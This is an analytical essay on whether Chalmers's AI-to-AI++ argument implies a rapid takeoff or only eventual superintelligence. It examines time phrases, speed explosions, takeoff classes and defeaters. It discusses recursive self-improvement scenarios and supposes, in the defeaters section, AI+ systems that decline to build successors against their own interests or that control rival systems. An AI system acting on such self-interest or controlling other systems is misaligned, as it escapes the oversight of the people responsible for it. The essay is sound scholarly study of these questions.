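# Does the argument from AI to AI++ establish a rapid takeoff or only eventual superintelligence?

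## The argument and the meaning of its time words

The argument from AI to AI++ is a philosophical argument that machines as intelligent as humans, once they exist, will lead to machines far more intelligent than any human. The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument its best-known form in 2010. It has three premises, and Chalmers qualified each with a phrase about time, either "before long" or "soon after". These phrases are so vague that someone can accept every premise and still not know whether the move from human-level to superintelligent machines would take days or centuries.

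The central idea dates back to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". His reasoning concerns the order in which the machines appear, each better than its maker. It doesn't show how quickly they appear, although the word "explosion" suggests suddenness.

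The question of duration is still open. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) ask whether society faces explosive change over months or slow shifts over decades. They list Chalmers's paper among works on "fast AI take off or intelligence explosions". A fast takeoff and an intelligence explosion are different things, and much of the difficulty in reading Chalmers comes from conflating them.

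### The levels and the premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, defines three levels of machine intelligence. He uses "AI" to mean artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, which he also calls superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers present the argument as a talk, complained in a piece for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) that Chalmers refused to define any of these terms. The printed paper does define them, but its comparison with a mouse comes with no scale for the distance between a mouse and a genius. Two people watching the same machines could therefore disagree by years about when AI++ arrived.

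The definitions also rest on assumptions that Chalmers states openly. He assumes that intelligence exists and can be compared between systems, though for readers who doubt this he later offers a version of the argument about specific capacities, such as programming. He measures intelligence by behaviour alone, which lets him set aside whether an AI++ would be conscious. He also treats intelligence and speed as separate, so on his account thinking the same thoughts faster does not make a machine more intelligent.

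The simplest version of the argument has two premises. There will be AI+; and if there is AI+, there will be AI++; so there will be AI++. This version contains no time words at all. Chalmers then split the support for AI+ into two steps and added his qualifiers:

1. The equivalence premise: there will be AI, before long, absent defeaters.
2. The extension premise: if there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
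3. The amplification premise: if there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.

The conclusion is that there will be AI++ "before too long", again absent defeaters. A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop.

Chalmers supports the equivalence premise by arguing that the brain is a machine which people will eventually be able to emulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it too. The extension premise depends on people building AI by a method they can easily improve, as they can nearly every program and learning algorithm. The amplification premise repeats Good's reasoning and depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence bring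 proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

### How long is "soon"?

Chalmers stipulated values for the time words but said that the precise values "are not too important". The table lists his official values alongside the tighter ones he mentions.

| Phrase | Interval | Stipulated value | Tighter value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "before long" | from 2010 to AI | within centuries | within decades, according to many advocates |
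| "soon after" | from AI to AI+ | within decades | within years |
| "soon after" | from AI+ to AI++ | within decades | within years; for some, within days or even sooner |
| "before too long" | from 2010 to AI++ | one "before long" plus two "soon after"s | none given |

He describes that last sum as close enough to "within centuries", if one reads the phrase loosely enough to allow an extra century or so. As for "soon after", he thought "within years" would not be unreasonable, and chose "within decades" because it was conservative and still interesting. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his 2012 response to 26 commentaries, he kept both values and added that tighter readings are possible. The phrases had already begun to loosen in other hands. Uziel Awret (2012), in the *Introduction* to the commentaries, glossed "soon after" as decades or years. (The ant is his as well.)

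These values are all upper limits, so the premises would be true if AI arrived in 2290, AI+ in 2350 and AI++ in 2410, and also if AI arrived in 2030 and both later levels followed over a weekend. The economist Robin Hanson pointed out this range early, in *When Is "Soon"?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He contrasted Chalmers's "within centuries" with scenarios from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a seemingly harmless machine in someone's basement becomes powerful enough in a few days to take over the world. Hanson suspected that scenarios like these had inspired Chalmers, although Chalmers wrote only about centuries.

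The time phrases are broad mostly because that makes the premises easier to believe. When the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky objected that the brain might be too complex to emulate before long, Chalmers answered that he had been relying on a timescale of centuries. In what he called "seat-of-the-pants estimates", he guessed that people would be able to simulate individual cells and their connections very well by 2100, then allowed another century for any remaining structure and one more for the body and its surroundings. The objection would have been much stronger if the argument had claimed emulation within decades.

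The phrase "within centuries" does rule out relying on slow, ordinary growth to reach AI++, but it doesn't favour a fast route over a steady one. Hanson had also argued that the conclusion was too weak to matter, because ordinary growth would reach AI++ anyway, as IQ scores rise by about three points a decade (the Flynn effect) and culture develops alongside them. Chalmers replied that this ignores the timescale. Three points a decade makes 90 points in 300 years, which is AI+ at best, and he saw little reason to expect cultural growth to cover a gap like that between mouse and human in the same period.

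In 2010, Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI before about 2040, but he put the probability of its arrival before 2100 at over one half. He distrusted predictions that extrapolated from hardware, because he thought that software was the main bottleneck and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Others had predicted earlier dates. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, the novelist Vernor Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030. These dates do not show how quickly superintelligence would follow human-level AI, whether it arrives early or late. For example, a person may expect AI in 2035 and then sixty years of gradual improvement.

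### Intelligence explosions and speed explosions

Much of the sense of hurry around this subject comes from a separate argument, which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out in 1985. Chalmers calls its outcome a speed explosion. Suppose that computer speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that human-level AIs take over the designing. They need two years for the first doubling. They now run twice as fast, so they get through the next two years' worth of work in one calendar year, and the next in six months. The intervals form a series:

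2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

On these assumptions speed passes every finite level before four years are out.

An intelligence explosion is growth in intelligence through systems that design better systems. Chalmers calls it logically independent of a speed explosion because either could happen without the other. If only speed explodes, the machines do the same thinking in less and less time. A human-level machine running a million times faster is still AI by his definitions, not AI+. If only intelligence explodes, each system designs a more intelligent successor but takes as long as its designer did, and might well take longer if the problems get harder.

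Put the two together and the result is dramatic. Chalmers imagines a machine that can produce, within two years as the machine experiences them, a successor both twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. If that could go on for ever, there would be infinitely many generations within four calendar years. (It couldn't go on for ever, as he points out, because physics sets limits; but he doubts that human thought is anywhere near them.)

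The 10% gain in intelligence per generation contributes very little to the rapid takeoff, which depends on the doubling of speed. If AI++ requires a hundredfold increase in intelligence, a multiple Chalmers uses elsewhere for illustration, reaching it at 10% per generation takes 49 generations, since 1.1^49 is about 107. Those generations take 98 years if each lasts two years, but less than four years if speed doubles each time, so that each generation lasts half as long as the one before.

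Chalmers's use of the word "singularity" can obscure the difference between a rapid takeoff and eventual superintelligence. In 2010 he reserved it for an intelligence explosion through Good's mechanism, with or without a speed explosion, so a singularity could be slow. He opened his 2012 reply by defining a singularity as a "rapid increase" in intelligence, then said he had argued in the original paper for superintelligence within centuries, unless defeaters intervene. Both statements can be true, but an argument for superintelligence within centuries does not show that the increase would be rapid.

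### Bostrom's scale

A finer vocabulary came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* sorts "takeoffs" by the clock time between human-level machine intelligence and superintelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book's fourth chapter, gives his three classes. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades to centuries. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, reports the same boundaries, and so does *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). (A takeoff of three weeks seems to have no class.)

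On this scale, Chalmers's stipulated "decades" is a slow takeoff, his "within years" is moderate, and the "days" he attributes to others is fast. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely and said only that a slow one could not be ruled out, so Chalmers's cautious choice of "decades" falls in the class Bostrom considered less likely. Bostrom based his view on a simple equation in which intelligence grows faster as more effort goes into improving it and more slowly as improvement gets harder.

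Chalmers's "within decades" matches Bostrom's takeoff classes only roughly. Each of Bostrom's classes covers a range of durations, whereas "within decades" sets only an upper limit and so also allows for a week. Bostrom also times the whole transition, while Chalmers allows one "soon after" for the step from AI to AI+ and another for the step from AI+ to AI++. Two steps of sixty years each would satisfy his premises and take 120 years in all.

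The terms "fast" and "slow" are also not standard. The Global Priorities Project counts days, weeks or months as fast and years or decades as slow, so a three-month takeoff is fast on its scale but moderate on Bostrom's. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a "rapid takeoff" position in which AI systems that automate AI research compress years of progress into months or weeks, and it classifies this position as both "fast" and "moderate". A usable definition of rapid takeoff is therefore a passage from AI to AI++ that takes a few years at most.

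People also use different endpoints for a takeoff. Genewein and colleagues describe superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of humans. The Global Priorities Project would accept either a machine that far exceeds human capacities in almost all areas or a world in which AI does almost all economically productive work. A society might meet some of these criteria long before it had a system as far beyond Einstein as Einstein is beyond a mouse. AI Impacts notes that the criteria for a takeoff having occurred are generally ambiguous. A forecast of "five years" means little until the forecaster specifies which events start and end the interval.

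### Four possible conclusions

With the durations separated, the argument has at least four candidate conclusions, listed here from the weakest to the strongest:

1. There will be AI++ at some time. This is eventual superintelligence, with no limit on how long it takes.
2. There will be AI++ within centuries.
3. There will be AI++ within decades of AI.
4. There will be AI++ within years of AI, or less. This is rapid takeoff.

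Each conclusion holds only absent defeaters. Conclusion 4 implies conclusion 3, and conclusion 2 implies conclusion 1. Conclusion 3 implies conclusion 2 only if AI itself arrives within centuries, which the equivalence premise supplies. Without that premise, AI++ could arrive in the year 5000, twenty years after AI. If all three premises are true at their stipulated values, conclusion 3 follows, though only approximately, because the argument adds decades to decades. Conclusion 4 requires the tighter reading of "soon after", which Chalmers thought reasonable but did not build into the premises.

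## What the premises prove about time

Chalmers supports each premise with a further argument in numbered lines. In the argument for the step from AI to AI+, "soon after" comes from a definition. The argument for the step from AI+ to AI++ omits it, and Chalmers adds a premise afterwards to supply it.

His two arguments for the equivalence premise have a weakness of this kind. The emulation argument claims that people will have the capacity to emulate the brain "before long". He supports that claim by observing that computers can simulate physical processes as closely as anyone likes, and that science keeps getting better at simulating biological machines. These are reasons to think that emulation is possible and getting nearer, but they don't set a date, which is why he later had to offer estimates in centuries. The evolutionary argument gives reason to think that designers with foresight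 would be much faster than evolution, but that puts no useful limit on how long they would take, because evolution took hundreds of millions of years. A process a thousand times faster than 500 million years of evolution would still take 500,000 years.

### From AI to AI+

The extension argument runs as follows:

1. If there is AI, people will produce it by an extendible method.
2. If people produce AI by an extendible method, they will have the capacity to extend the method soon after.
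3. Extending the method will yield AI+.
4. So, absent defeaters, if there is AI, there will soon after be AI+.

Chalmers defines an extendible method as one that can "easily be improved, yielding more intelligent systems". He thinks lines 2 and 3 follow immediately from this definition, which leaves only line 1 to defend.

Whether line 2 follows depends on what "easily" means. An easy task can still take a long time, as growing an oak from an acorn does. If "easily" includes "quickly", then line 2 is true by definition, but line 1 becomes the claim that people will build the first AI by a method they can improve quickly. Chalmers's evidence for line 1, that people can improve nearly all programs and learning algorithms, is good evidence that somebody will improve the first AI, but it gives little idea whether that will take one year or forty.

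So the definition assumes the time claim. Just before the argument, Chalmers generalises that technological advances soon make every computational product obsolete. This gives the claim some support, because it is evidence about calendar time. But a product becomes obsolete as soon as something slightly better appears, while getting from AI to AI+ requires improvements that cover the whole upper half of the human range.

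Line 3 also leaves the timing open. Extending a method once yields a more intelligent system, which might be about as clever as a good graduate student. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers said that "small finite extendibility is enough" for this step. He is right that a finite number of improvements would do, but he doesn't say how many it would take or how much time would pass between them.

The speed of progress also depends on who makes the improvements. IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* defends the explosion, but starts it from a system that can do AI research, which is a more demanding starting point than Chalmers's. The essay's reason is that a system that barely counted as human-level, clever enough to be a general household help, might be unable to work in an AI laboratory. Growth would then go on as usual, still limited by the depth and speed of human thought. Most people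 can't improve a learning algorithm, so a machine that only just meets Chalmers's definition of AI might not be able to either, and human researchers would then have to get from AI to AI+ at their own pace.

Some methods of creating intelligence are not extendible. Chalmers's example is biological reproduction, which produces human-level intelligence every day but offers no obvious way to produce greater intelligence. In 2012 he relied mainly on brain emulation to support the equivalence premise, because complexity and luck make the argument from evolution less secure. But emulation is not clearly extendible either, because once a simulation reproduces someone's brain accurately, making it more accurate does not make the person cleverer. Emulation therefore gives the least direct support for the arrival of AI+, even though it best supports the arrival of AI.

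Chalmers accepts that emulation would need another method to supplement it, but he replies that a method people can't extend may soon lead to one they can. Scientists could study or modify emulated brains, and emulations could do research themselves, on fast hardware or in large clusters.

Emulation is perhaps the best case for a short interval between AI and AI+. Suppose a good research group would take 200 years to find an extendible method. Emulations of that group running at 1,000 times natural speed would need about ten weeks. They could also experiment on copies of themselves, so many experiments would speed up too. But their speed depends on the hardware, and the first emulation might well run slowly, because somebody will probably build it as soon as computers can run one at all. At a tenth of natural speed, the emulated group would need 2,000 years, so the original scientists would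 find the method first.

### The induction from AI+ to AI++

For the amplification premise, Chalmers turns Good's reasoning into a mathematical induction, a form of proof that goes from each member of a series to the next. He calls the first AI+ AI₁ and its creator, whether human or artificial, AI₀. The gap in intelligence between them is δ (delta), and one system counts as significantly more intelligent than another if the gap is at least δ. Each later system, AIₙ₊₁, is one that AIₙ creates and that is significantly more intelligent than AIₙ. The argument is then:

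1. If there is AI+, there is an AI₁.
2. For every n greater than 0, if there is an AIₙ, then absent defeaters there will be an AIₙ₊₁.
3. If there is an AIₙ for every n, there will be AI++.
4. So if there is AI+, then absent defeaters there will be AI++.

Line 1 is true by definition. Line 3 requires the steps to add up to the distance between AI+ and AI++. Chalmers ensures this by treating δ as a ratio and superintelligence as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, say 100. The number of generations is then the logarithm of 100 to the base δ. If each gain is 10%, δ is 1.1, which gives the 49 generations mentioned earlier.

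Treating δ as a ratio makes the series much shorter. If δ were a fixed tenth of human intelligence, the machines would need 990 generations to reach the same target. Chalmers also admits that for any measure of intelligence on which the argument succeeds, there will almost certainly be a rescaled measure on which it fails, so he restricts the argument to measures that fit people's intuitive judgements.

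In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI researcher Hutter shows that whether intelligence goes to infinity can depend on the scale used to measure it. His example is a world that consists only of chess, in which perfect play has an intelligence of 1 and the best program at time t has an intelligence of t. Intelligence rises steadily to 1 and stops. If we instead measure the same programs by 1/(1 − I), where I is the original score, intelligence goes to infinity as t approaches 1, even though the programs play exactly as before. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible and doubts that a real intelligence explosion would accompany the infinity.

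The argument depends mostly on line 2, and line 2 depends mostly on the proportionality thesis, which Chalmers calls the most crucial assumption in the argument. The thesis implies that if AIₙ is 10% more intelligent than its creator, the best system AIₙ can design is at least 10% more intelligent than the best its creator could design. Chalmers lists three ways the thesis could fail: intelligence might have an upper limit; returns might diminish, so that a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain and then a 2.5% gain; or more intelligent systems might not be better designers.

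In its favour, he points out that fairly small differences between people seem to produce large differences in what they design. His example is Alan Turing, who differed only modestly from an average person on a scale from mice to superintelligence, but designed a computer when the average person would have designed nothing important. He also weakens the thesis to make it easier to defend. It needs to hold for only one class of systems, rather than all possible minds, provided that people can create the first members and the systems can keep producing more of the same class. It also needs to hold for only a limited number of steps, perhaps a hundred or so.

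The premises concern what a designer can make, however long it takes. Turing's superiority over the average person doesn't show that a machine 10% better than Turing would finish its next design sooner than he finished his.

The thesis is far from obvious in other fields. In 2012 Chalmers repeated a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences. In the parody, a "superteacher" is better than all existing teachers at every teaching activity, including training teachers, so superteachers should train even better ones and produce a "teaching explosion". Chalmers replied that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the limits of the brain would probably bring diminishing returns. One could add that even a successful teaching explosion would be slow, because each generation of teachers has to study before it can teach.

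The same delay would affect one of Chalmers's own examples. He suggests that people might enhance their brains, genetically or otherwise, and that the enhanced people might then find further enhancements. He expects this to be at best a first stage, partly because biological processing is slow. But suppose genetic enhancement made each generation 10% more intelligent than the last, and each generation took 25 years to grow up and do its research. The hundredfold increase would take 1,225 years. Whether or not such people count as AI+, they would be increasing intelligence by the mechanism Good described.

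The four lines of the induction do not limit the time between AIₙ and AIₙ₊₁. Later in the paper, Chalmers gives a more formal version that replaces intelligence with any capacity G that helps its possessor create systems with more of G. He derives that each system can create a successor with at least δ times as much G. This formula has no variable for time either. Chalmers writes early on that the argument for an intelligence explosion suggests "a rapid step from AI+ to AI++", but after finishing the original induction a few pages later, he acknowledges that its conclusion "omits the temporal claim".

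### The premise about fast hardware

Chalmers restores the time claim by adding the premise that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than human brains. He infers that the steps from AI+ onward will probably be much faster than the step from humans to AI+. Replying to a critic in 2012, he stressed that extendible methods play no part in the case for the amplification premise. The word "easily" therefore can't support the time claim, and "soon after" depends on the hardware premise alone.

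"Much faster than the step from humans to AI+" compares the lengths of steps but doesn't limit the total time. Suppose that people take 20 years to get from AI₀ to AI₁ and that every later step is ten times as fast as the first, so each takes two years. The remaining 48 steps then take 96 years, which is too long even for the stipulated "within decades", although the hardware premise is true.

Fast hardware also speeds up only part of the work. Besides thinking, designers have to run experiments, have chips made, and train and test the new system. A designer who thinks a million times faster than a person doesn't make a factory run a million times faster, and a training run still takes as long as the available chips need. Suppose a two-year generation consists of 18 months of thinking and six months of waiting for everything else. If the thinking took no time, 49 generations would take 24½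 years instead of 98, which is much faster but still not a rapid takeoff.

Hutter points out that somebody has to manufacture the new hardware, though he expects this to get faster as well. On his account, machines and robots in factories build it, while AI systems design better computers and better machines to build them, at an increasing pace. If he is right, the six months of waiting would shrink with each generation. But that conclusion depends on a different premise, about how fast the whole industry improves, which the speed of the designers' own hardware doesn't establish.

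Hutter also raises the problem of limited information. If an agent runs faster but its surroundings don't speed up, it has more time to think about each observation. He thinks its decisions should improve, but there may be a limit to how much it can do with the information it has. A fast designer waiting for an experiment's result might soon run out of useful things to think about it.

Vinge (2003), in *Technological Singularity*, an annotated version of his 1993 essay, gives a reason to expect short generations that seems stronger than the argument from hardware. He states the premise that the induction lacks, which is that greater-than-human intelligence will make progress much more rapid and will probably create still more intelligent entities "on a still shorter time scale". He compares this with evolution. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, because selection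 has to try everything out in the world, while people can try many things out in their heads first. A superhuman designer might similarly need fewer experiments, which would reduce the time spent waiting for results as well as the time spent thinking. But the analogy supports one great acceleration, from natural selection to human thought, and a series of shrinking intervals needs a further acceleration at every small step.

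Chalmers distinguishes speed from intelligence but then relies on a premise about hardware speed for his claim about time. This is consistent, since a fast mind can use its speed to design an intelligent one. But it means a rapid takeoff requires support from outside Good's reasoning.

Chalmers himself found it hard to separate speed from intelligence. In 2012 he suggested that even if humans were already near the limits of what algorithms can do, greater speed and larger numbers might produce something very close to AI++. He imagined a being that could achieve in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses in five years, a speed-up of about 158 million times. He compared the gap between this being and us to the gap between a human and a dog, if not a mouse. However, most of the real project's money went on plants to produce uranium and plutonium, and faster thinking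 would not have finished that work in a second. Replying to Hutter in the same article, Chalmers conceded that the boundary between speed and intelligence isn't easy to draw, and proposed to settle by stipulation which improvements count. If speed counts as intelligence, a speed explosion could itself take machines most of the way to AI++, but otherwise fast hardware only affects how long each generation lasts.

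The hardware premise applies only from AI+ onward. If humans do the research to get from AI to AI+, they do it at human speed.

The assumption that all of a designer's work is thinking is easiest to see in Eliezer Yudkowsky's 1996 version of Solomonoff's speed explosion. As Hutter quotes it, Yudkowsky first said that computing speed doubles every two years. He then restated this as every two "years of work", and then as every two "subjective years of work", meaning years as the worker experiences them. Once AIs do the work, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the intervals add up to four years.

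The series follows if one grants the restatements. But the original two years were calendar years, in which engineers both thought and waited for factories. Calling them all "subjective years of work" counts the waiting as thinking. Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky later marked the article "obsolete" and no longer endorsed the argument from hardware trends.

### Shrinking steps and lengthening intervals

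The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected to the induction itself. In his commentary, which Chalmers quotes, he called the argument unsound because a series of increases "each exponentially smaller than the previous one, will reach a limit". For example, under the diminishing returns that Chalmers had described, if the first gain is 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on forever, the machines keep improving but never become more than about 21% more intelligent than the system they started from.

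Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked the definitions. A system counts as AIₙ₊₁ only if it is more intelligent than AIₙ by at least δ, a fixed positive amount, so a series of ever smaller gains isn't the kind the argument describes. This reply is logically correct, but it doesn't resolve McDermott's worry. If real gains shrink, at some point no system qualifies as the next AIₙ₊₁, and line 2 is false. Chalmers accepted that critics could still question line 2, and said he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries had focused on the proportionality thesis.

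Even if his reply succeeds completely and every generation brings the full 10% minimum gain in intelligence, the argument sets no maximum for the time each gain takes. The gains can stay the same size while the intervals between them grow.

Robin Hanson had raised this possibility on the Extropians mailing list fourteen years before Chalmers's paper. Becoming more intelligent, he suggested, might get harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer to get smarter still, and he thought people knew far too little to rule it out. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Re*, a post to the list, quoted this and answered with his halving series. Extra intelligence wasn't needed to outrun a task of increasing difficulty, he wrote, because "all you need is recursive Moore's Law". (Moore's law is the observation that computing power doubles about every two years.)

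His answer would work if the premise were true, because any finite amount of thinking would fit into four years if speed went to infinity in that time. The next day Hanson (1996), in *Re*, replied that computer power does not equal smartness, and that Yudkowsky would need a more detailed argument to show that it doubles every two subjective years. Both points apply equally to the premise about fast hardware. Yudkowsky later treated the subject as less settled. In *New report*, which announced his paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he hoped that economists would work on the open problems the paper posed.

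How long the hundredfold increase takes depends heavily on the intervals between generations. In each row of the table, the first generation takes two years, every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, and intelligence reaches the hundredfold increase after 49 generations.

| Length of each generation | First 10 generations | All 49 generations | The 49th alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| half as long as the one before | just under 4 years | just under 4 years | a fifth of a microsecond |
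| always two years | 20 years | 98 years | 2 years |
| 10% longer than the one before | about 32 years | about 2,100 years | about 194 years |

The induction holds in all three cases. Every system creates a successor that exceeds it by the full δ, and every row ends with AI++.

The halving case can't be literally right, because no machine could design, build and test another in a fifth of a microsecond. There must be some minimum interval, but a short one adds fairly little to the total. If the intervals halve until they reach one month and then stay there, the 49 generations take about seven and a half years. With a minimum of six months, they take 26½ years.

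When every generation takes two years, intelligence grows exponentially, at almost 5% a year. Exponential growth is not necessarily explosive, though people often use the words as if they meant the same thing. A post on the singularity on a blog from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy gives the example of a savings account that pays 1% interest. The balance grows exponentially, but the owner does not experience a "wealth explosion". At 1% a year, a hundredfold increase takes 463 years.

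If each system is 10% more intelligent than the last and takes 10% longer to produce, intelligence rises by the same amount every year, a twentieth of the original human level. It grows exponentially with the generation number but only linearly with time. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad takes such a hypothesis to require accelerated growth. By that standard, the proportionality thesis could hold at all 49 steps without producing a singularity. If each generation still gained 10% but took 21% longer than the one before, growth would slow down from year to year. The machines would need roughly 108,000 years to reach AI++, and Chalmers's induction would still be sound.

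### What follows without a premise about generation time

Conclusion 1, eventual superintelligence, follows from the supporting arguments alone. If people build AI and can extend it to AI+, and if the proportionality thesis holds for enough generations, there will eventually be AI++, absent defeaters. This is because the process has a finite number of steps, each of which takes a finite time.

The other three conclusions all need a premise about generation time, the calendar time one system takes to produce a significantly more intelligent successor. Even conclusion 2, which looks undemanding, needs one. If AI arrives in 2100 and "within centuries" means by 2400, 49 generations have to average about six years each, and the series with lengthening intervals misses the date by many centuries. Conclusion 3 does roughly follow from the three main premises with their time words included, but those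 words already limit the intervals, and the induction gives no reason to accept that limit.

How strict the limit must be depends on the size of the steps. The table shows the average generation time required for a hundredfold increase in 30 years, as an example of "within decades", and in three years, as an example of a rapid takeoff.

| Gain per generation | Generations needed | Average for AI++ in 30 years | Average for AI++ in three years |
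|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 463 | 24 days | 2.4 days |
| 10% | 49 | 7 months | 22 days |
| 100% | 7 | 4.3 years | 5 months |

With large steps, seven doublings at five months each would be enough for a rapid takeoff. But doubling a system's intelligence may well take a designer longer than raising it by 10%, so nobody can choose the step size and the generation time separately. Chalmers's argument fixes neither, because δ is whatever gap separates the first AI+ from its creator.

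Estimates of how long takeoff would take have to come from evidence about how research proceeds. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, at least estimated his intervals one by one, allowing, for example, five to ten years between a general theory of problem solving and self-improving AI. Someone who believes in AI++ within three years, in steps of 10%, has to defend the claim that a new generation of machines will arrive every three weeks on average, including the time needed for experiments, training and any new chips.

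## What "absent defeaters" excludes

Each of Chalmers's premises includes the qualification "absent defeaters" as well as a phrase about time. He needs the qualification because his supporting arguments are about capacities, and neither people nor machines do everything they are able to do. In a footnote, he connects capacity to action with the principle that someone who has the capacity to do something, is sufficiently motivated and is in reasonably favourable circumstances will do it. A defeater stops people or machines from using their capacity by leaving them without sufficient motivation or reasonably favourable circumstances.

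Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances. Chalmers mentions global war, a nanotechnology accident that ends technological progress, and shortages of energy or money. Motivational defeaters are failures of will or deliberate opposition. People may lose interest in creating AI+, or governments may use laws, money or armies to prevent it. Either kind could occur before AI, between AI and AI+, or between AI+ and AI++.

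Other obstacles count against the premises themselves. A structural obstacle, such as diminishing returns, is a reason the capacity for further improvement is missing. Human intelligence might also fall just short of what it takes to design anything more intelligent, which Chalmers calls "failure of takeoff". Machines might keep getting better at one self-improving skill, such as programming, without getting better at science or anything else that people care about. He calls this a correlation obstacle.

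Suppose that in 2200 the world is at peace, laboratories are well funded, and everybody wants AI++, but machines have been stuck slightly above human level for a century. No defeater has occurred, so the amplification premise is false in this case.

Chalmers did not think he had a knockdown argument against any of these obstacles. He considered defeaters a more serious threat to the conclusion than structural or correlation obstacles, and he thought the most likely defeaters were motivational. But he found it "far from obvious" that there would be any.

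### Who would stop, and why

Chalmers thought it possible that most people would turn against creating AI or AI+ as it drew closer, but he was less sure that anyone could prevent it forever. When he discussed with cadets and staff at West Point whether the American government might try, the consensus was that it wouldn't, because stopping would only make it more likely that a foreign power built AI or AI+ first. This is a good reason to doubt that one country would stop alone, but a weaker reason to doubt that rivals would stop together, since a ban that bound all of them would remove the fear of another country getting there first.

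AI+ systems might also be unwilling to create successors. Their designers might make them so, or they might be intelligent enough to see that successors would be against their interests, since building a more intelligent rival carries much the same risk for them as building AI+ does for people. Believers in an intelligence explosion can answer that a single AI+ that strongly wants to create better ones would be enough. Chalmers accepted that this may be right if that system comes first. If other AI+ systems already exist, they might control it and block the path to AI++.

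The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, in his commentary on Chalmers's paper, proposed deliberately creating a defeater. His "AI Nanny" would be an AI+ that detected and blocked further attempts to build AI+ until people understood the risks better. Chalmers replied in 2012 that a nanny would be much harder to build than an ordinary system of the same intelligence. By the time it was ready, somebody would have an ordinary system one level higher, making the nanny obsolete. He conceded that an enormous worldwide project might avoid this, but a single rogue project could still ruin the plan.

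His reply depends on how fast the levels follow one another. Suppose the nanny takes two years longer to build than an ordinary system of its level. If a new generation arrives every month, the nanny is 24 generations out of date when it is finished. If a new generation takes ten years, the nanny is ready eight years before any system can outclass it. The most likely kind of defeater is therefore much easier to bring about in a slow transition than in a rapid one.

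### The charge of emptiness

Massimo Pigliucci thought the qualification made the argument worthless. In his piece for IEET, he took "absent defeaters" to mean absent "anything that may get in the way". He recalled that Chalmers, when asked what defeaters were, had answered, more or less, anything that humans or nature could throw at the development of AI. Pigliucci complained that without a classification of defeaters, the argument amounts to "X is true (unless something proves X not to be true)".

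This complaint would be fair if the gloss were correct. If every possible cause of failure counts as a defeater, "absent defeaters, there will be AI++" means only that there will be AI++ unless something stops it, which one could say of any outcome, however implausible.

But the printed paper defines a defeater more narrowly, as something that prevents a capacity from being used. Chalmers writes that counting anything that would prevent a singularity as a defeater would make the conclusion nearly trivial. "Absent defeaters, pigs will fly" is false on his definition because pigs have no capacity to fly. The paper also contains the classification that Pigliucci missed in the talk.

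Pigliucci's paraphrase may also reflect a confusion about the word "defeater". In the theory of knowledge, a defeater is usually evidence that undermines a reason for believing something. Chalmers's defeaters are events and conditions in the world, such as a nuclear war, which might stop the process his argument describes without proving the argument wrong.

So the charge fails, as long as people can tell a missing capacity from one that circumstances prevent anyone from using. They often can, since a law against building AI+, for example, doesn't make engineers any less able to build it. It is much harder to tell whether a shortage removes the capacity or only prevents its use.

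### Shortages of computing power

Chalmers divides defeaters into two kinds in a footnote, where he admits that there is "a blurry line" between circumstances that stop someone from using a capacity and circumstances that mean the capacity was never there. He says resource limitations might fall on either side, but that this won't matter much for his purposes. It matters a great deal, however, for how fast AI++ would follow AI, because a shortage of computing power is one of the main reasons to doubt that "soon after" is true.

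Suppose an AI+ has worked out how to build its successor, but training the successor would take ten times as many chips as exist. Whether the AI+ has the capacity to create it depends on what we mean by "can". A pianist in a house without a piano can still play the piano, in an ordinary sense of the word. If the AI+ is like the pianist, it has the capacity, and the shortage is a defeater. But the AI+ may be more like an engineer who could build a bridge to the Moon if only there were enough steel. That engineer can't build the bridge, so the AI+ would lack the capacity, and the induction from AI+ to AI++ would fail at this generation.

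Chalmers's premise is that AI++ follows AI+ within decades, absent defeaters. If a chip shortage counts as a defeater, no shortage can refute this claim. Suppose factories need 300 years to supply enough chips, so AI++ arrives 300 years after AI+. The premise could still be true, because a defeater was present for most of that time, but it would not have helped anyone estimate when AI++ would arrive. If the shortage is instead a missing capacity, the premise does predict when AI++ will arrive, and the prediction may well be wrong.

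Chalmers classes resource limitations as situational defeaters in both the main text of the paper and his 2012 reply. He concedes that most feedback loops in nature "run out of steam" for lack of resources such as energy. However, he thinks that foreseeable energy supplies will probably suffice for many generations of AI+, that the machines are likely to find ways to exploit more, and that something similar holds for money. This addresses whether resources will run out, but not how quickly they will arrive. For example, a country with enough fuel for a hundred new power stations may still take five years to build each one.

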